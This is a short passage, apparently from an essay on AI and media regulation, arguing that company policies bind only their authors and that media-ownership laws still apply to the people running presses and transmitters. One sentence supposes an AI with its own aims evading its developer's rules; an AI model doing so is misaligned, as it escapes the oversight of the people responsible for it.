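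Both policies bind only the company that wrote them. An operator could train an open model instead, and a state could build its own. An AI with its own aims might evade its developer's rules, but it would still need people to run the presses and transmitters. Laws on media ownership apply to those people whether a person or an AI wrote the script.
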